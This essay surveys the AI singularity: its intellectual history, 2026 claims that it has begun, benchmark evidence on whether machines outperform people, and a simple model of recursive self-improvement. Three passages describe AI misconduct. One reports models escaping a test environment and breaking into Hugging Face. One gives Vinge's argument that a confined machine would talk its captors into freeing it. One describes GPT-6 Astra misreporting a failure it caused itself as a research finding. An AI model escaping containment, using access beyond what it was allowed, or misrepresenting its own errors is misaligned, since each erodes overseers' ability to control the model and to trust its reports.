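# The AI singularity as the end of human competition in cognitive work, and the futures proposed for it

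## What people mean by the AI singularity

The AI singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. In the borrowed sense, the function is the rate of progress (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. In 2026 the heads of several large technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, though not all meant the same thing by it.

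### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of the singularity usually start with a sentence in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not record who chose the word "singularity", and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

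In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

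That proviso is important, but Good still favored building the machine. His paper's abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer in expecting the machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

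Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He based his argument on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests each solution slowly in the real world, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such experiments much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological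 improvement of the brain.

Vinge did not believe that Good's machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Confinement would also fail, he argued, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, which competition would then favour.

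In a shorter passage of the same essay, Vinge expected automation to take "higher and higher level jobs" as the singularity approached, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. He treated this job loss as a symptom of the approaching singularity.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and then accelerate until people and computers essentially merged around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Kurzweil has since repeated that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He reserves the word singularity for 2045, sixteen years later, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His confidence rests partly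 on his own scoring of his past forecasts, which he rated 86 percent accurate in 2010. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

### Three claims under one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" had enough different meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

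The first is accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. Technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole. It holds that all social and technical progress so far has come from human brains, and that a future shaped by better minds would differ in kind from the present. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a superhuman intelligence's plans would require being as intelligent as it is, just as predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing at its level.

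Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky also holds it. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until there are machines far more intelligent than any human.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress departs from the old curve once machines are doing the research.

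A record year for new companies or new theorems supports the core claim about acceleration, but it is weak evidence that improvement in AI has become self-sustaining, and even weaker evidence that the future has become unknowable.

### The claim about human competition

A fourth, related claim, about competition between people and machines, bears most directly on jobs, ownership and political power. It is that there will be a threshold past which no human, alone or helping a machine, does any cognitive task better or more cheaply than machines alone. A cognitive task here means work whose result depends on thinking and can be sent as information, such as a proof, a diagnosis, a contract or a computer program. The term excludes physical work, such as bricklaying or nursing a patient by hand.

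Machines might cross the threshold and then improve only slowly, without an explosion. Progress might also accelerate for many years while people remained useful as the machines' partners. And the future might become impossible to forecast well before machines outperformed human experts at every cognitive task.

The threshold is related to two better-known ideas, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task about as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains; Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early description of it. Neither is the same as the threshold, because neither definition includes cost. If an AGI does a job about as well as an accountant but costs more to run, the accountant keeps the job. Even a superintelligence could leave people with ordinary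 work for a while if it were so expensive to run that its owners saved it for problems nobody else could solve.

### Who said in 2026 that it had begun

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, went first. LaPresse (2026) reported that in a podcast published in early January, he said "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return. He meant that AI was now growing exponentially and irreversibly, and that "an incredible future of abundance for everyone" lay ahead. xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round, which is a reason to treat the claim with some caution. Electrek (2026) noted that Musk had predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't. His wording also changed within weeks, when he described Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents talk to one another, as "just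 the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026).

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, followed on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast. "This is the moment." A year earlier, he had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon". He described a change without any obvious break, in which people would still have families, play games and swim in lakes while machines took over more and more of the thinking. Reporters supplied their own definitions of the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez defined it as AI that surpasses humans, while ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it as AI that can improve itself.

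Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in did not prove the point. He said a singularity would also require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. These criteria concern independence, so a machine could outperform every human and still not meet them.

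In August Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", using the term in an economic sense. *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026) reports that they defined it as a huge turning point in long-term trends, such as people starting companies at a markedly higher rate. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, by Stripe's figures, the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, and the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the 2025 intake had at the same stage.

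These data cover Stripe's own customers, and the Collisons also gave the singularity as a reason to keep their company private. However, Kahn cites a broader analysis of US census data that shows a similar trend: the number of one-person firms has jumped 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. If AI tools explain the jump, as the analysts believe, it is evidence of rapid change, but also that machines had not yet crossed the threshold, because a human founder still added value to the AI's work.

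Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most careful definition in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. The lecture, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), defined the singularity as a state in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark said that research productivity had been falling for half a century even as the number of researchers grew. He argued that AI was about to reverse this decline, and pointed to its work on long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with it from scratch, and its growing ability to operate laboratory equipment. At Anthropic, researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

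Clark's evidence fits his definition well, at least for mathematics and software, where results arrive quickly. It does not show that AI has reached the threshold, and he did not claim it had. Even in programming, his strongest case, he described AI as more capable and efficient than "the vast majority" of software engineers rather than all of them.

Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Kahn quotes the phrase without defining it, though the metaphor suggests that most of the change is still to come.

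In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although his earlier statements had put the world past the event horizon in 2025 and in the singularity by July 2026. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, gives the most likely explanation for the inconsistency, which is that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, so a speaker can move the date without contradicting any definition.

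### Whether a stated threshold helps

Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, had complained about this years before. In a conversation published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Booch said the word "singularity" was so imprecise, and carried so much emotional and historical baggage, that "it's hard to have a rational discussion therein". He said the same of AGI, and added that both terms are often most useful for selling books. At the time, Booch expected AGI to be a few generations away. That forecast looks much too slow after the results of 2026, but his complaint about the vocabulary doesn't depend on it.

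Stating the threshold answers part of the complaint, because people can then check whether machines have crossed it. A single cognitive task that a person, or a person working with a machine, still does better or more cheaply is enough to show that they have not. In the same conversation, Marcus doubted that there would be a single magic moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines advance along some of them sooner than others. The definition above allows for this uneven progress, since it dates the singularity to when people, with or without machines, lose their advantage in the last remaining task.

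The answer is weaker where people disagree about what "better" means. A computer can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable procedure for ranking two legal strategies or two novels. A definition also doesn't remove the hopes and fears Booch had in mind, most of which concern what happens afterwards.

Writers on the subject propose several outcomes. One is abundance, in which AI makes most goods and services so cheap that nearly everyone can live well, as Musk and Altman both promise. Another is authoritarian drift, a sudden or gradual move towards rule by a few people whom the rest cannot remove or restrain. Vinge relayed an early hint of this from the engineer Eric Drexler, who said that governments with another powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Machines might also rule, or humanity might die out, a possibility Vinge listed. Kurzweil hopes that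 people will merge with machines, but the philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that whoever emerges from such a radical change may not be the same person. Change may also stay slow because computing power, energy and the complexity of the real world limit it, as many of the researchers who doubt a sudden takeoff expect.

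## What losing at every cognitive task would mean, and how close machines are

The claim that nobody can compete with machines can mean any of four things, which may come true many years apart. Suppose a publisher is thinking of replacing a translator with an AI system. The system passes the quality test if it translates better than the translator, and the cost test if it costs less for work of equal quality. It passes the contribution test if the translator's corrections never improve its drafts enough to be worth the fee. Some readers may still want a translation by a person even if they couldn't tell the two apart, so the system passes the preference test only when buyers no longer care whether a person did the work.

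Machines must pass the tests of quality, cost and contribution on every cognitive task to cross the threshold at which people can no longer compete. They don't have to pass the preference test, so customers who want a human could still pay people for work beyond the threshold.

A machine that passes one test may be far from passing another. Physical work lies outside the threshold, but it is the clearest example. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take forty years to reach 10 percent.

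The contribution test is the strictest of the four because a machine has to pass it with every possible helper. Even if most people would make the machine's work worse, it would fail the test if one specialist could improve the work for less than the improvement was worth.

### What the surveys of AI researchers measured

The best-known forecasts of when machines will outdo people come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish at AI conferences. AI Impacts (2022) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

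Both definitions combine quality with cost. AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt. These instructions remove the preference test. The word "unaided" covers only part of the contribution test, because a machine that can manage without help might still do better with it. "Every task" includes physical work such as bricklaying, so in that respect the surveys' definitions are stricter than the threshold.

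In October 2023 AI Impacts put these questions to 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports their combined forecast, which gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and the same chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

Asking about tasks rather than occupations moved the forecast by 69 years, a gap that is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too, as Grace and colleagues point out. Some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations, so few had to reconcile the two. "Task" may suggest something short with a clear end, while "occupation" suggests colleagues, clients and responsibility for mistakes. The people asked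 about occupations also had to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to give later dates.

The dates also change a lot between surveys. The 2022 respondents had given 2060 and 2164, so in fourteen months the forecasts moved 13 and 48 years closer. The 2047 date was in the news again when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the study, for instance in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, but it is still based on answers from October 2023.

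At least one of the survey's narrower forecasts now looks far too slow. VentureBeat reported that respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026, three years after the survey. The researchers may have been more mistaken about mathematics than about any other field, so this doesn't show that the 2047 forecast is wrong by the same factor, but it is a good reason not to rely on that date.

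### What happened in chess

Chess is a rare case in which machines have had time to go through most of the sequence. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, narrowly passed the quality test by beating the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½. It fell far short of the cost test, since IBM had built a single machine at great expense and retired it after the match. Cost was no longer an obstacle by 2006, when Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

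People could still add something to a computer's play, however. Kasparov had promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer, and in 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people and machines enter in any combination. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded that weak players who used their computers well could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used theirs badly. For years afterwards, writers on automation offered such teams as a model for office work.

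The amateurs' skill was in steering the programs, deciding which positions to search more deeply and what to do when the programs disagreed. As the programs improved, they needed less steering. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and beat the leading conventional program. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like, the great majority of games now end in draws. That suggests the human contribution has shrunk to almost nothing, though a run of draws can hide a small advantage.

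Chess programs went from beating the best humans to hardly needing human help in roughly fifteen or twenty years. They have still not passed the preference test, because far more people follow Magnus Carlsen's games than games between programs that would easily beat him.

Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can play millions of practice games in a day. In work without these features, the stages may take longer or come in a different order. For example, a customer-service system may be cheaper than human staff long before it does the job better.

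### Whether people improve a machine's work

Most studies of human-AI teams compare the team with a person working alone, which shows whether the machine helps the person. The contribution test instead compares the team with the machine working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared human-AI teams with people alone and machines alone. Across 370 measured effects, the teams on average did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or machine alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together improved results when people were more accurate than the machine, but worsened them when the machine was more accurate. The losses were mainly on decisions, such as whether an image was fake. Teams did better at creating things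 such as text, though only about a tenth of the effects concerned creation.

This is probably because a person who is usually less accurate than the machine can help only by knowing when to overrule it, and people judge this poorly. But these results are out of date. Many of the systems were simple classifiers, and nearly all were several generations older than today's language models. Many of the participants were also volunteers with no special expertise.

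Two later medical trials found the same pattern with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues (2024) gave fifty doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) tested 1,298 members of the British public. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full written scenario. People who described the scenario to the same models in their own words named one less than 34.5 percent of the time.

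In both of these trials, the researchers had already written up the case, complete and in order. The trials therefore left out a large part of diagnosis, which is finding out what is wrong with a patient who is frightened, vague or mistaken, so they don't prove that doctors add nothing. The British trial suggests that a lot depends on that part.

### METR's measurements of November 2026

The most closely watched measure of how far machines have come is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR assembles tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, establishes how long each takes a skilled person, and has each model attempt all of them. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

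$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes. It can still fail at shorter tasks, and its horizon for 80 percent success is always lower, often by a lot.

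Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. By February 2026 the test set was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and none were left to establish its upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

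METR responded with a larger set of tasks and published the results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best models of March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

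Following a report in The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, rounded the result up to a full working week, but a forty-hour week is about 50% longer than 27 hours. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, a limitation METR acknowledges. Measuring them would be expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to attempt one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming a programmer with a job would agree to do it.

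In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27 hours anywhere from about 12 to 62. The trend could still be distorted if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

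Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth on the chart took little improvement in the models. Beyond 30 minutes the relation is close to METR's straight line, so this criticism barely affects the recent part of the trend.

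METR also added tasks that require judgement and have no answer a computer can check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

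The models had nonetheless improved. A year earlier METR rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can meet this minimum standard and still not be one that a researcher would choose to run. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, and its researcher Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish. The tasks are important despite being few, because choosing what to investigate is part of AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress in that field had nearly doubled in speed.

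### Mathematics and paid professional work

The latest results leave people very little to win at tasks where a computer can check the answer. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest graded problems. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

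Paid office work is harder to score, and the two main attempts have produced very different results. Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* from the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote and completed the tasks, and other professionals compared their work with a model's without knowing which was which. At launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied a little under half of the comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent.

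The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues (2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. A project counts as done only if a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) gives the scores Anthropic published in November 2026: 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

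In late 2025, models matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed at nearly all the freelance projects. The results differ because the testers asked for different things. A GDPval task comes with a complete brief and the necessary files, and typically ends in one document, spreadsheet or set of slides. A freelance project may need a dozen files that fit together and open properly, and one serious fault makes the whole project fail. The 41.3 percent is a share of selected projects that a freelancer could do remotely from a brief, without joining a company or keeping a client happy for a year. As Hinchcliffe rightly warns, it is not a share of the world's jobs.

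Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test that was closer to a job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and that if an employee had handed in any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

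While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and it then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A careful junior researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. Fable 5.1, given many examples of the house style, drew a chart too crowded to read. But Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and the staff had begun to hand that work over to it.

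### From checkable tasks to all the others

Many people who share METR's chart take it as evidence about work in general, although it measures software tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the usual message is that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. People who disagree about how near the threshold is mainly dispute whether results on software tasks extend to other work.

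One reason for doubt is the way companies train their models. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result immediately, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress for signs of acceleration. Three had sped up since the arrival in 2024 of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On those three, reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but with only about a year of earlier data, a change would have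 been hard to detect.

The Remote Labor Index is evidence on the other side. Much of its work is visual, and people judge the projects by eye, based on whether a client would accept them rather than whether they pass an automated test. Yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. METR's ratings of evaluation designs also rose. Evidently, either much of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, or companies have found ways to train them on work that is harder to check.

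AI companies' own use of agents may be the best guide, because their staff give agents real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its agents, which complete without help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The coding failures don't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgement, since coding counts as checkable work. Large, tangled systems with unwritten requirements seem to be a separate obstacle.

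If agents finish 46 percent of tasks of that length, their horizon on OpenAI's real work must be about two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's best figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam finds a much wider gap at higher reliability. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time inside two companies with the length expected from METR's chart for the same models. The expected horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. According to Faisal, the real horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

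Naam's ratios deserve some caution. The expected horizons are extrapolated from a general index of capability, not measured by METR on those models. Some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in a postscript. And Anthropic, whose models lead on several tests, has published no comparable data. But the gap is tenfold or more at both levels of reliability, and nobody has convincingly explained it away.

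The implications depend on whether the gap is stable. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant tenfold gap is a delay of one year, and a 41-fold gap is a delay of about nineteen months. METR's chart would then forecast real work well, but a little early. A widening gap would matter far more, because it would mean that real work is on a slower trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and by Faisal's account it has roughly tripled since June. That is a few months of data from two companies, too little to settle the matter, though a few more such reports might.

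### Which tests machines have passed

The table sets the kinds of work discussed so far against the three tests that make up the threshold.

| Kind of work | Quality | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Passed in 1997 | Passed by 2006 | Passed, or very nearly |
| Mathematical problems with a checkable answer | Passed on almost all benchmark problems | Probably passed | Passed on benchmarks, not in all research |
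| Well-defined software tasks of up to about a day | Passed about half the time or more | Usually passed | Not passed, because people still catch failures |
| Freelance digital projects | Passed for about two in five | Passed for some, once a client counts the checking | Not passed |
| Designing research and judging arguments | Not passed | Cheap, but below the required quality | Not passed |

Models cost so little to run that it can seem obvious they are cheaper than people. Research by Epoch AI, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, the text of a long report costs less than a dollar, not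 counting the tokens the model reads or uses for reasoning.

Unreliable work also adds the cost of checking it. Suppose a client spends $50 worth of staff time checking each project an agent delivers, and 41 percent are acceptable. The client then spends about $120 on checking for every usable project, before paying for the agent or for the failures. On a small job, that could wipe out the saving. Machine labour at the frontier is not always cheap either, because hard problems can consume a great many tokens. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, which is more than almost any employee costs. That spending may well be worthwhile if the agents do the work of a large team.

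Mathematics offers the most interesting evidence on human contribution. Models solve benchmark problems by themselves, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis began with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guiding the approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His role was roughly that of the person in a freestyle chess team, who still helped choose the direction but could no longer keep up with the play. Nobody knows whether the model would have found the same path alone.

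The human contribution is easier to see in less well-defined work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to release. A company may leave these decisions to people partly out of caution, so the arrangement alone doesn't prove that people make them better. Stronger evidence comes from METR, where researchers reviewed the evaluation designs the models proposed and preferred their own. Machines would have to outperform people at every cognitive task to cross the threshold, so this one exception is enough to show that they had not crossed it in November 2026.

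## How AI research done by AI could carry machines past people

Machines could close the remaining gap with people through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The idea goes back to Good's intelligence explosion, which started with a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual activity. In the current version, the loop starts earlier, when machines do part of the research and people do the rest.

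### The loop step by step

AI researchers think of something to try, write the code for an experiment, run it and work out what the result means. As AI models improve, companies give them more of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's own figures. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

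Some of this research makes AI software more efficient. A new training method might reach the same ability with half the computing, or a better way of running a model might produce the same answers on half the chips. The company can then run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns, or run a better model for the same cost. It uses the extra or better copies for more research, and the loop repeats. New chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use better software almost at once, so most analyses of the loop cover only software.

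OpenAI may have enough chips to match the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and on a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for roughly a day of a researcher's work. The 20 million figure rests on the assumption, which could easily be wrong, that a model good enough to replace an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

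### A simple model with a fixed number of chips

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much efficiency each round of research buys. Let $R$ be all the research done so far and $A$ the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do in a month. The simplest model has two equations:

$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = cA$$

The number $r$ is the return to research. If $r = 2$, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient. The second equation assumes that AI does all the research, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to the software's efficiency. The constant $c$ depends on the number of chips, which the model holds fixed.

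To double $A$, researchers have to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of $A$ therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last one did, but the software now does research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the one before:

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At $r = 2$, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The infinite series adds up to $12/(1-0.707)$, or about 41 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite, a singularity in the mathematical sense. At $r = 1$, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. Efficiency keeps rising, but the first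 five doublings take almost ten years and the sixth takes more than four.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known objection to an explosion amounts to a claim that $r$ is below one. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". They argued that the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress slows. They were thinking mainly of the human brain, which they expected programmers would need to understand before writing software as intelligent as a person. AI companies got around that obstacle by training large networks on huge amounts of data, with little understanding of the brain.

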